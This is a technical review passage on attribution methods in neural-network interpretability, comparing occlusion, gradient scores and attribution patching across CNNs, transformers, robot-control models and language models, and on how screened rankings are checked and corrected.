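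The location of high scores is a poor measure of their faithfulness. If a classifier recognises boats mainly by the water around them, a correct score will highlight the water and fail a location test. On the Faithfulness Estimate, occlusion came first on four models, integrated gradients on two and input times gradient on two, but the differences between methods were not statistically significant after correction for testing five measures (p = 0.055). On another faithfulness measure, every average was between −0.072 and 0.085, and the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). The study is therefore good evidence that the location of high scores changes with the model, but it shows little about whether the scores also change in how accurately they estimate the effect of removal.

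Nishankar and colleagues also measured how much the scores shift when the image changes slightly, where a lower number means more stable scores. Occlusion scored 0.94 on ResNet-50 and 1.00 on ViT-B/16, and integrated gradients scored 0.89 and 1.11, but input times gradient scored 0.91 and 3.29. A single gradient was much less stable on the plain transformer, and adding up gradients along a path avoided most of that instability.

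Even these differences are hard to attribute to architecture, because the models also range from 9 million to 88 million parameters and only one is a pure convolutional network. Software choices also affect the results. When the researchers reimplemented Grad-CAM and computed it at a slightly different point in ViT-B/16, its instability fell from 1.94 to 0.27.

### A benchmark that found little difference

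Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They tested 17 methods with 20 measures on photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space. For each type of data, they used one transformer and two models that they class as convolutional. They too scored inputs rather than internal components.

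They then compared how much each method's rank changed between models. For most methods, the rank changed about as much between a convolutional network and a transformer as between two convolutional networks. They concluded that their results did not support the idea that the methods behave fundamentally differently on transformers. The exceptions were the Grad-CAM family and layer-wise relevance propagation, which required different propagation rules in the two kinds of model.

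Their tables rank 14 methods on convolutional image classifiers and 17 on the transformer, because three methods need attention weights. Without those three, the two faithfulness rankings for photographs have a rank correlation of about 0.72. The corresponding figures are 0.88 for scans and 0.60 for point clouds. The three scores of interest moved as follows on photographs, where 1 is best and tied methods share a rank:

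| Method | Rank on convolutional networks, out of 14 | Rank on the transformer, out of the same 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 8.5 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 4.5 |
| Input times gradient | 10 | 6.5 |

Both gradient methods did relatively better on the transformer, and occlusion did slightly worse. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the location scores.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

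Klein and colleagues used no location measure. Their faithfulness ranking combines 11 measures, which often disagree. Occlusion ranked second of 17 on one measure and sixteenth on another. It did well on a measure that alters whole regions of the image, much as occlusion does, and badly on measures that delete a few pixels at a time. A study that relies on one measure can therefore easily reach a different conclusion from one that combines many.

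The results also depend on which models are tested. The only image transformer in the 2024 benchmark was DeiT, a plain design similar to ViT-B/16. Nishankar and colleagues found the lowest correlations when they compared other models with EfficientViT, which the 2024 benchmark did not include.

Averaging also tends to make rankings look more similar. Klein and colleagues combined results across datasets and measures before ranking the methods, which reduces chance differences. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods separately for each model on one measure, and on some models the scores were nearly identical. On MobileViT-v2, five methods tied at 0.90, so a change of one or two points could reorder half the list.

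In both studies, the Grad-CAM family behaves differently across architectures. When that family is excluded, the average correlation of 0.60 in the 2026 study is as high as the lowest of the three figures from the 2024 benchmark. The remaining variation between models is moderate, and neither study shows that it depends on whether a model is a convolutional network or a transformer.

### Few regions or many

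Removal scores also depend on how a model combines evidence. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, used a method that scores image regions to investigate how many parts of an image different classifiers need. They divided each of 5,000 photographs into 49 patches and searched for sets of patches that preserved at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence when everything else was blurred. A set qualified only if no smaller part of it met that threshold. One photograph can have several such sets.

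They next deleted patches from each set, one after another, and counted the subsets that kept at least half of the original confidence. A higher count means that confidence fell more gradually as they deleted patches. The table gives the average count per photograph for some of their models.

| Model | Sufficient sets | Patches in each set | Subsets keeping half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
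| VGG19 | 6.93 | 7.17 | 330 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues call a model disjunctive if it can decide from any of several small sets of patches, and compositional if it combines many patches to reach its answer. Convolutional networks with newer training were disjunctive, and ordinary transformers were compositional. Two models did not fit this division. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, had many small sets but also lost confidence gradually. DeiT-S, a transformer, became disjunctive when its developers trained it by distillation to imitate a convolutional network, so training can change this behaviour without changing the architecture.

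Removing one region at a time can miss regions that a disjunctive classifier uses. If the classifier can recognise a bird from either its head or its wing, the two regions are redundant, so occlusion and gradients can both give them low scores.

Suppose instead that a compositional classifier adds up similar amounts of evidence from eight regions. Hiding one region removes about an eighth of the evidence, so occlusion gives every region a small score above zero. It detects all eight, but their scores are so close that noise can easily change their ranking.

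If internal components behave like image regions, removal should miss more of them in disjunctive models, which include many convolutional networks. Close agreement between gradients and removal in those networks would be weaker evidence that the scores are right, because both methods could be missing the same redundant channels.

This is an inference, because Jiang and colleagues started from small sets of patches with the rest of the image already blurred, rather than removing single patches from intact photographs. The sets must also overlap. In the newer ResNet-50, 11 separate sets of about 6 patches would contain about 65 patches, but the image has only 49. A patch that belongs to every set would still get a high occlusion score, and the counts don't show how common such patches are.

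### The effect of normalization

To find which design features caused the difference, Jiang and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T with one change after another. They first reduced the area that each layer can draw on, then replaced layer normalization with either batch normalization or group normalization, which rescales groups of channels together within one image. The table gives the number of subsets that kept half the confidence.

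| Version | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,360 | 7,268 |
| Smaller area | 3,090 | 4,276 |
| Smaller area, group normalization | 7,477 | 7,039 |
| Smaller area, batch normalization | 673 | 943 |

Reducing the area lowered the counts by about 40%. Switching from layer normalization to batch normalization lowered them by a further 78% in both models, to roughly the level of ordinary convolutional networks. Smaller sets have fewer subsets, but that can't explain this drop for ConvNeXt, whose sets averaged 6.56 patches before the switch and 6.50 after it.

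Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalization lets a few channels dominate because, unlike layer and group normalization, it rescales each channel separately. In the last block of ConvNeXt, the most active channels did stand out much more with batch normalization. High activity alone doesn't show that these channels also have the largest effects, but if they do, they would be easier to rank than channels whose effects are similar.

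According to the theory behind LibraGrad, layer normalization distorts gradients. In this experiment, normalization also changes what the trained model learns to rely on, which can alter even exactly measured removal scores.

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether different models rely on the same image regions. They found the regions that mattered most to one classifier, showed only those regions to another and recorded its confidence. Models of the same type responded most similarly. Regions chosen for the older convolutional networks worked well for every type, but regions chosen for ConvNeXt worked less well for the older networks. The correct ranking of an image's regions can therefore differ between models.

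### Internal components in two robot-control models

The most direct evidence about internal components comes from two vision-language-action models, GR00T N1.7 and $\pi_{0.5}$, which control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in both models. They scored the output of the attention block in each layer of the transformer that generates the movements.

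They used 10,000 moments from recorded robot tasks and altered the instruction in five ways. They replaced words with synonyms or more general terms, reversed directions such as "left" and "right", named objects that were not in the scene, or deleted the instruction. They then inserted activations from the original instruction into the run with the altered one. The metric was the error in the predicted movement. They took the gradient from the altered run, which is correct for this direction of patching.

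After scoring every layer with gradients, they patched a selection of layers to check the estimates.

| Model | Linear correlation with patching | Rank correlation with patching |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

The gradient estimates ranked the layers in almost the same order as patching in GR00T N1.7, but they were nearly useless in $\pi_{0.5}$. They were worst in layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, where restoring the original activations lowered the error by 0.05 to 0.35 but the gradient predicted a rise of 0.0002 to 0.0013. Because the predicted changes were so small, a researcher who relied on them would have dismissed layers with large effects.

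The wrong signs are only part of the problem. Without the reversed directions, the rank correlation for $\pi_{0.5}$ rose to only 0.251, which is not statistically significant. For the other alterations, the estimates were reasonably good in early layers but fell increasingly short in later ones.

Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that $\pi_{0.5}$ may saturate or cross a threshold when directions change, and that nonlinear effects build up over the layers after a patch. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because the movement module of GR00T N1.7 has 32 layers and its estimates were accurate. The two models' movement modules also receive the instruction differently. The one in $\pi_{0.5}$ shares attention with the part of the model that processes images and text, while the one in GR00T N1.7 reads that part's output through separate cross-attention layers. The models also differ in size, training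 and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

Larger changes in activation would make a straight-line estimate less accurate, but the study does not show whether $\pi_{0.5}$ had them. Wulff and Cangelosi measured how each altered instruction changed the pattern of similarities between inputs, and it stayed fairly stable in $\pi_{0.5}$. However, their measure subtracts the average activation first, so it would miss a large shift that all the inputs share.

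### Learned features in a convolutional network and a transformer

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) studied internal components in both a convolutional network and a transformer, but did not compare occlusion and gradient scores. Flovik trained sparse autoencoders on a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16 and ranked the learned features by their average activation for each class. He then weakened a class's top feature by editing the final layer's weights. In both models, this sharply reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on the others.

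The similarity is weak evidence about architecture, because Flovik took the features from the end of each network, just before the class scores. Hardly any nonlinear steps remain at that point, so most of the operations that distinguish the two families have already taken place. A comparison at an early or middle layer would be more informative.

### The case for and against an architecture effect

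The best evidence for an effect comes from changing one part of a model and leaving the rest alone. Jiang and colleagues did this with normalization, and LibraGrad did something similar for gradients by repairing the backward pass. Both experiments link a specific operation to a change in scores. Neither shows that the transformer architecture as a whole is responsible, and layer normalization also occurs in convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt.

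Comparisons of whole model families are much less consistent. The difference between the two robot-control models is as large as any difference reported between a convolutional network and a transformer. Results can also vary widely inside one network, as they did between the attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small and between gates before and after batch normalization in a ResNet-18. Researchers can use the fact that a model is a transformer to decide which failures to look for, but the type of component, the place where it is scored and the operations after it better predict whether the ranking will hold.

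ConvNeXt would be a useful test because it combines convolutions with layer normalization. If gradient estimates matched the measured effects of removing its channels as well as they do in a ResNet, layer normalization would be a less likely cause of the failures in transformers. If the estimates were poor but improved when the model was retrained with batch normalization, there would be much stronger evidence that layer normalization causes those failures. Jiang and colleagues have shown that ConvNeXt can be trained with batch normalization without losing accuracy.

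## Screening by gradient and checking by removal

Gradient scores can be accurate in one model and nearly useless in another, and it is hard to predict which. Researchers therefore often use them only as a screen, scoring every component by gradient and then patching the highest-ranked ones to measure their true effects. This takes a small fraction of the passes needed to patch every component, but it can miss an important component with a low gradient score.

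### The procedure and its cost

Kramár and colleagues recommend screening in this way and add a test for missed components. The whole procedure has five steps.

1. Score every component by attribution patching on every pair of inputs, taking the gradient from the run that will receive the patch.
2. Average the absolute scores over the pairs and sort the components.
3. Starting at the top, patch one component at a time on every pair and replace its estimate with the measured effect.
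4. Stop when the measured effects become too small to matter, or when the compute budget runs out.
5. Estimate how large an effect any unchecked component could still have.

Suppose a researcher wants to rank the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 pairs of inputs. In the table, a backward pass counts as two forward passes.

| Approach | Calculation | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Patch every head | 1,024 × 100 | 102,400 |
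| Screen by gradient | (2 forward + 1 backward) × 100 | 400 |
| Check the top 50 heads | 50 × 100 | 5,000 |
| Screen and check | 400 + 5,000 | 5,400 |

Screening and checking together take about a nineteenth of the compute needed to check every head. Nearly all of it goes into the checks, so a more elaborate gradient score is worthwhile only if it makes enough of them unnecessary. The query-key fix from AtP\* adds less than two forward passes per pair, which is less compute than checking two more heads. GradDrop adds up to 32 backward passes per pair in this 32-layer model. Over all the pairs, that is as much compute as 6,400 forward passes, or checking another 64 heads.

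The saving grows as components get smaller. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so patching each one on 100 pairs would take about 46 million passes, while the screen would still take 400.

### Why checking finds only one kind of error

Checking the top-ranked components by patching removes false positives but leaves false negatives in place. If the gradient overestimates a component, the component appears near the top of the list, where patching reveals its true effect at the expense of one wasted check. A component that the gradient underestimates may fall below the point where the researcher stops, and then nobody measures it.

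*When Attribution Patching Lies*, by Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang, describes a false negative of this kind in GPT-2 small. On the John-and-Mary task, one head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest effect of the 144 heads, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimates its effect at 0.174 and ranks it 27th. A researcher who checked only the top 20 heads in that ranking would have missed it, but checking the top 30 would have been enough.

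The checks also show whether the screen is working. If the measured effects bear little relation to the gradient estimates, the order of the unchecked components can't be trusted either. Wulff and Cangelosi found this way that the estimates had failed in the robot-control model $\pi_{0.5}$. Patching a few components from the middle and bottom of the list makes the test stronger, because checks at the top can't reveal underestimates further down.

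### Bounding the effects that were missed

AtP\*'s random-subset test puts a limit on what the screen could have missed, without patching each remaining component separately. Kramár and colleagues set aside the top-ranked components and draw random sets from the rest, including each component with a small probability $p$ (they used 1% or 3%). They patch all the components in a set together, on a randomly chosen pair of inputs, and record the effect. For each component, they then subtract the average effect of the sets without it from the average effect of the sets that contain it. If effects add up, this difference is an unbiased estimate of the component's own effect.

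The test asks whether a component's effect could be as large as some threshold $\theta$. It uses the statistic

$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar{\imath}_+ - \bar{\imath}_-|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/n_+ + s_-^2/n_-}}$$

where $\bar{\imath}_+$, $s_+$ and $n_+$ are the average effect, standard deviation and number of sets that contain the component, and the minus signs mark the same quantities for the other sets. A large $t$ means that the measurements would be unlikely if the effect were as large as $\theta$. The researcher computes the corresponding probability for every unchecked component, keeps the largest one, and looks for the smallest $\theta$ at which it is still below, say, 1%. The conclusion is then that, with 99% confidence, no unchecked component has an effect larger than $\theta$.

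Testing many components doesn't weaken this conclusion. If one component has an effect larger than $\theta$, the test gives a wrong answer only if it fails on that particular component, and the chance of that is at most 1%.

In the example with 1,024 heads, 2,000 random sets at $p = 3\%$ would include each unchecked head about 60 times and bring the total to 7,400 passes. How tight the bound is depends on how much the effects vary between sets. When Kramár and colleagues tried the test on a single pair of prompts, the bound reached the size of the largest missed effect fairly early. Over many pairs, where the screen had missed nothing large, the bound kept falling as they added samples.

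The bound depends on effects being roughly additive. If components interact in pairs, the estimate for each one is off by $p$ times the sum of its interactions with the others. For example, if those interactions sum to 2.0 and $p = 3\%$, the error is 0.06. A smaller $p$ reduces this bias, but each component then appears in fewer sets. The test also assumes that the measured effects are close to normally distributed. If they are not, Kramár and colleagues suggest resampling the data instead.

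Even a tight bound applies only to the average effect of removing one component. Two heads that can replace each other may both fall within the bound, and so may a head whose positive and negative effects cancel out across inputs.

### A second-order estimate of the error

Zhang and Wang try to identify unreliable estimates from derivatives alone. They extend the Taylor expansion behind attribution patching by one term. If a patch changes a component's activation by $\delta$, the true effect is

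$$E_c = \hat{E}_c + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi$$

Here $\hat{E}_c$ is the attribution-patching estimate and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. The middle term measures how much the slope changes in the direction of the patch. The remainder $\Phi$ is at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$, where $L_3$ bounds how fast the Hessian changes between the original and patched activations.

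Their reliability score compares the middle term with the estimate:

$$R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat{E}_c|}$$

A score far below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The correction adds the middle term to the estimate. This requires the product $H\delta$, called a Hessian-vector product. A program can compute it without building the whole matrix $H$ by differentiating the gradient a second time, which takes one extra backward pass.

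For a large patch, the remainder can be bigger than the correction. The multi-step form divides the patch into $K$ equal steps and recomputes both derivatives at the start of each step:

$$\hat{E}_c^{(K)} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla m(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_k)\,\delta\right], \qquad a_k = a_c + \frac{k}{K}\,\delta$$

This reduces the limit on the error by a factor of $K^2$, so five steps make it 25 times smaller.

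For the saturated attention head from the discussion of transformers, the gradient predicts that the attention weight will fall by 0.003, but it actually falls by 0.88. The second-order term adds 0.017, bringing the estimate to 0.020. The reliability score of 5 correctly marks the estimate as untrustworthy, but the corrected value is still far too small. With five steps, the estimate is 0.95, close to the true value.

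The reliability score works as a rough filter. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The misranked head in GPT-2 had a reliability score of 1.32. The one-step correction raised that head's estimate from 0.174 to 0.404 and moved it from 27th to 12th in the ranking.

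### Errors by model and task

The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Zhang and Wang used three tasks, which were the John-and-Mary task, factual recall, and completing a span of years. They swapped names in the John-and-Mary task and replaced one word with a random token in the other two. IG is integrated gradients on a single-component path, with ten steps.

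| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | IG | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2 small, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 75.1 |
| Pythia-410M, years | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 | 39.7 |
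| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 63.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 25.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – | 21.2 |
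| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – | 89.5 |

The one-step correction helped everywhere except on the names task in Pythia-410M, where it more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches so large that the remainder outweighs the second-order term. Using three or more steps fixed the problem, but using more than ten brought little further improvement.

The one-step correction made the estimates more accurate but barely changed the overall order of the heads. The Kendall correlation with the true ranking was between 0.35 and 0.72 for attribution patching, and the correction never raised it by more than 0.015. The gains came near the cut-off between the heads a researcher would keep and those they would discard. On the names task in GPT-2, the estimated top 15 heads included 93% of the true top 15 before the correction and 100% after it.

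### An unexplained error in integrated gradients

Zhang and Wang agree that integrated gradients on a single-component path should converge to the exact patching effect, and they treat it as the most accurate method possible without patching. Yet its error is 32% to 64% on the three factual tasks where they ran it, and they don't explain why.

Too few steps can't fully explain the error. On the names task in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. On the factual tasks, integrated gradients and the five-step correction agree to within 0.5 percentage points, although both are far from the reference. Since both methods should approach the true effect, their agreement suggests that they estimate a slightly different quantity from the one the patching runs measured. If so, attribution patching's high errors on the factual tasks are partly due to the same mismatch.

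Later measurements on Gemma-2-9B, reported by the same two researchers and Minxing Zheng in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, fit the theory better. Integrating single-component paths for 256 neurons gave almost the same overall error as exactly patching a similar number. Using four or eight integration steps gave identical results to three decimal places.

### Where the error comes from

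Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from later layers, not from the nonlinearity at the component. They found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's own activation function, and that the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than with no correction.

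This shows that the activation function's curvature can't predict the error by itself, but the broader conclusion doesn't follow for neurons. If a neuron receives $z$ and outputs $h=f(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2m}{dz^2} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\,f''(z) + \frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial h^2}\,f'(z)^2$$

The first term is the local curvature multiplied by the slope of everything after the neuron. Zhang and Wang used $f''(z)$ without that slope. The slope varies greatly from neuron to neuron, so a weak correlation is unsurprising even if the first term dominates.

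Their results by component type suggest that the activation function is the main cause of error for neurons. The median errors in the table are much lower than the errors on the top five heads.

| Component | Model | Attribution patching | One-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
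| Neurons, after the activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Whole residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |
| Whole MLP outputs | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |

Patching a neuron before or after its activation function has the same true effect, but scoring it after the function lowers the error from 35.2% to 4.3%. The conclusion does hold for attention heads, because a head's output enters the residual stream through a linear operation, so any error must arise later. The large errors for whole layers also support the advice from Kramár and colleagues to patch large components directly.

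### GIM's results on single heads

GIM had a larger error than plain attribution patching in 12 of the 13 settings where Zhang and Wang compared them, and it recovered fewer of the most important heads. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching's top five heads included an average of 46% of the true top five, compared with 24% for GIM's.

These results show that GIM is a poor choice for deciding which single heads to check. They may not count against its intended use, since Edin and colleagues designed it to capture joint effects, and the results compare its scores with the effect of patching one head alone. Zhang and Wang accept this distinction.

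The comparison isn't completely consistent either. In a separate test on 20 prompts, GIM reduced the error for Pythia-410M's heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. That test covered all heads, not just the top five, so GIM may improve the typical estimate while making the largest ones worse.

### Correcting an estimate or measuring it

Patching a component gives its exact effect and is faster than computing the second-order correction. The correction takes two backward passes per component and input, or about as much compute as four forward passes, whereas patching takes one forward pass. For the 50 heads in the earlier example, the correction would take the equivalent of 20,000 forward passes, compared with 5,000 for patching. The reliability score takes the same amount of compute as the correction because it contains the correction term.

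Zhang and Wang also describe computing the corrections for all components at once, from a single Hessian-vector product. Because this product includes every patch, each component's correction also includes its interactions with all the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang later measured these interactions across the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B and found that they were typically 77 times as large as a head's own curvature.

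The later paper also found that one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact checks, partly because a computer can run many checks in parallel. On the names task, applying the five-step correction to 256 neurons in a Gemma-2-9B layer took 169 seconds, while patching all 14,336 neurons in that layer took 125 seconds. The second-order analysis helps explain why estimates fail, but a researcher who suspects an estimate is wrong should just patch the component.

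### Guided-AP: learning from the checks

Each exact check also reveals the size and direction of the gradient's error. Zhang, Zheng and Wang published Guided-AP in October 2026 to make use of this information. On a single prompt, many components have errors of the same sign, so a few checks can improve the estimates for components that nobody patches. With a budget of 256 checks per layer, the method works as follows:

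1. Score all neurons in the layer by attribution patching and divide them into eight equal groups by the size of the score.
2. Patch 64 neurons drawn equally from the groups, and calculate the error of each estimate.
3. Add the median of these errors to the estimates of all unpatched neurons.
4. Spend the other 192 checks on the neurons with the largest estimates.

The median keeps a few extreme errors from distorting the correction. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 but the mean is 0.20. The sample also has to cover the whole list. When the researchers instead calculated the correction from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings, and on the names task in Gemma-2-9B it almost doubled.

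The table shows how much Guided-AP lowered the average error compared with using the same running time to check only the largest estimates.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Names | Facts | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

In the 32-billion-parameter model, 256 checks cover only 1% of a layer's neurons. Checking alone took 6 to 15 times as long to reach the same accuracy. But some of the gain depends on numerical precision. When the researchers recomputed the reference effects with a more precise final step, the reduction for facts in Qwen3-32B fell from 17.5% to 8.2%.

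These gains matter less for ranking than they seem to. In Gemma-2-9B, the errors were already small before any checks, totaling 1.4% to 1.8% of all effects, and both methods already found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Adding the same number to every unpatched neuron's score also leaves their signed order unchanged. Guided-AP is therefore more useful for estimating the sizes of many small effects than for listing the most important components.

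### Reusing errors across prompts

Guided-AP can also estimate the gradient's average error for each component across many prompts. Zhang, Zheng and Wang tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts and averaged the gradient's errors for each measured head. They then added this average to the head's mean estimate over 100 new prompts, without patching those prompts.

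On factual recall, the correction lowered the error in the estimated average effects by 75% to 79%. Using the calibration measurements directly as the estimates was 6 to 15 times worse, because a head's estimation error varied less between prompts than its effect did.

On the John-and-Mary task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, the correction raised the error by 52%, probably because of how the researchers chose which heads to measure. On each calibration prompt, they patched the 32 heads with the largest estimates. Many heads were therefore measured only on prompts where their estimates were unusually large, and their errors on those prompts may not be typical. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. If a head's average error is 0.10, a learned correction of 0.25 leaves a larger error of 0.15. Measuring a random selection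 of heads on each prompt would avoid this bias but use more checks on unimportant heads.

The researchers also used the learned errors to choose which heads to check on new prompts. With 16 checks per prompt and a projected analysis of 10,000 prompts, this method lowered the error by 12% on the names task in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% on the same task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On factual recall, it raised the error by 18% to 20%.

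Where correcting the averages helped, it took about 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the compute used in calibration. With 100 prompts, as in the example with 1,024 heads, using that compute for more checks gave lower errors in every setting. Neither form of learning from calibration prompts reliably improved the list of the ten most important heads.

### Choosing a method

The table combines the advice from Kramár and colleagues with the later results. Gradients suit small components, which are numerous and behave more linearly, while patching suits large components, which are few and less linear.

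| Components | Inputs | Tolerance for misses | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers, or a few hundred heads | Few | Any | Patch everything |
| Layers at every position of a long text | One pair | Moderate | Patch blocks of components, then search the blocks with the largest effects |
| Layers at every position of a long text | Many pairs | Moderate | Patch random subsets |
| Heads, with their queries and keys | One pair | Low | AtP\*, checks from the top, then the random-subset test |
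| Heads, with their queries and keys | Many pairs | Moderate | Attribution patching with the query-key fix, then checks |
| Neurons, scored after the activation function | Many pairs | High | Plain attribution patching, with or without checks |
| Neurons, when the sizes of small effects matter | One pair | Moderate | Guided-AP |

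## Testing whether a ranking is right

For most trained networks, nobody knows the correct ranking, so researchers test rankings indirectly. They compare the scores with the measured effects of removing components, delete or restore components in ranked order, keep only the top-ranked components, or apply the method to a network built so that the correct ranking is known. A ranking can pass one of these tests and fail another.

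### Agreement with single removals

The most direct test removes each component separately and compares the measured effects with the scores. Occlusion passes by definition because its scores are those measured effects. The test can therefore show how well a gradient score approximates occlusion, but not which of the two is better.

The result also depends on the statistic, because extreme values affect linear correlation much more than rank correlation. Hanna and colleagues scored the 32,491 connections, or edges, between the components of GPT-2 small. On all six of their tasks, integrated gradients had a higher linear correlation with patching than a single gradient did. But the single gradient had the higher rank correlation. When they compared only the top of each list, integrated gradients generally agreed better with patching for about the first 50 edges, which matter most for a circuit.

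### Deletion and insertion curves

Researchers can also use the deletion and insertion tests described earlier, which remove or restore components in order of score, highest first. The result is usually the area under the curve of the metric. For insertion with $d$ components, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, write it as an average over set sizes:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} m(\text{top } k \text{ kept, the rest replaced})$$

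A ranking that does best on the deletion curve may not do best on the insertion curve. The table uses the redundant function from the worked examples, $\min(a+b,1)+0.3c$, with all three components set to 1. A lower sum is better for deletion, and a higher sum is better for insertion.

| Order | Metric during deletion | Sum | Metric during insertion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c$ | 1.3, 0.3, 0 | 1.6 | 1, 1, 1.3 | 3.3 |
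| $a, c, b$ | 1.3, 1, 0 | 2.3 | 1, 1.3, 1.3 | 3.6 |
| $c, a, b$ | 1, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 0.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 2.9 |

A ranking scores better on deletion if it puts the redundant pair together at the top, because the metric falls sharply only when both are gone. It scores better on insertion if it puts one of them last, because the second adds nothing once the first is back. The order from single removals, which puts $c$ first, is not the best on either curve.

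Both tests are partly circular, because they define importance by what happens when components are removed and so favour scores that predict the effects of removal. The first step of a deletion test removes a single component, which is what occlusion measures, so no score can beat occlusion at that step. The results also depend on the value that replaces a removed component. If the score and the test both use zeros, the test rewards the score for predicting the damage caused by zeros, including any damage from putting the network into an unnatural state.

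### Keeping only the top of the list

To test a circuit, researchers keep the highest-ranked components or edges and replace all the others with their values from a contrasting prompt. Mueller and colleagues measure the result by its faithfulness:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the metric with only the circuit kept, $m(N)$ with the whole network intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ with everything replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the whole network does. A value above 1 means the circuit favours it more strongly.

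An exact ranking of single removals can still produce a poor circuit, because occlusion measures each component with all the others intact, while a circuit has to work with nearly all the others replaced. In the redundant function, $a$ and $b$ both have an occlusion score of zero. Keeping only the top-ranked component, $c$, preserves 0.3 of the original 1.3, or 23%, whereas keeping only $a$ would preserve 77%. As in pruning, a researcher may discard a component and its backup together.

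Sometimes no single ranking is right for every circuit size. For the function $ab + 0.7c$, the best single component to keep is $c$, but the best pair is $a$ and $b$. A ranking that starts with $c$ can't have the best pair as its top two. This function lacks the property that Møller and colleagues call monotonicity, which means that the best set of each size contains the best smaller set. They accept that monotonicity is probably unrealistic for many models.

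### A network with a known answer

Researchers can avoid these problems by training a network to use a circuit that they specify in advance. Gupta and colleagues introduced InterpBench, a collection of such networks, in 2024. Mueller and colleagues used the same method to train a small transformer, with six layers and four heads per layer, on the John-and-Mary task. They calculated how often a ranking places a randomly chosen edge from the circuit above one from outside it. A random ranking should score about 0.5.

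| Ranking of edges | Score |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, blending activations | 0.81 |
| Single gradient, mean replacement | 0.78 |
| Single gradient, contrasting prompt | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, blending inputs | 0.71 |
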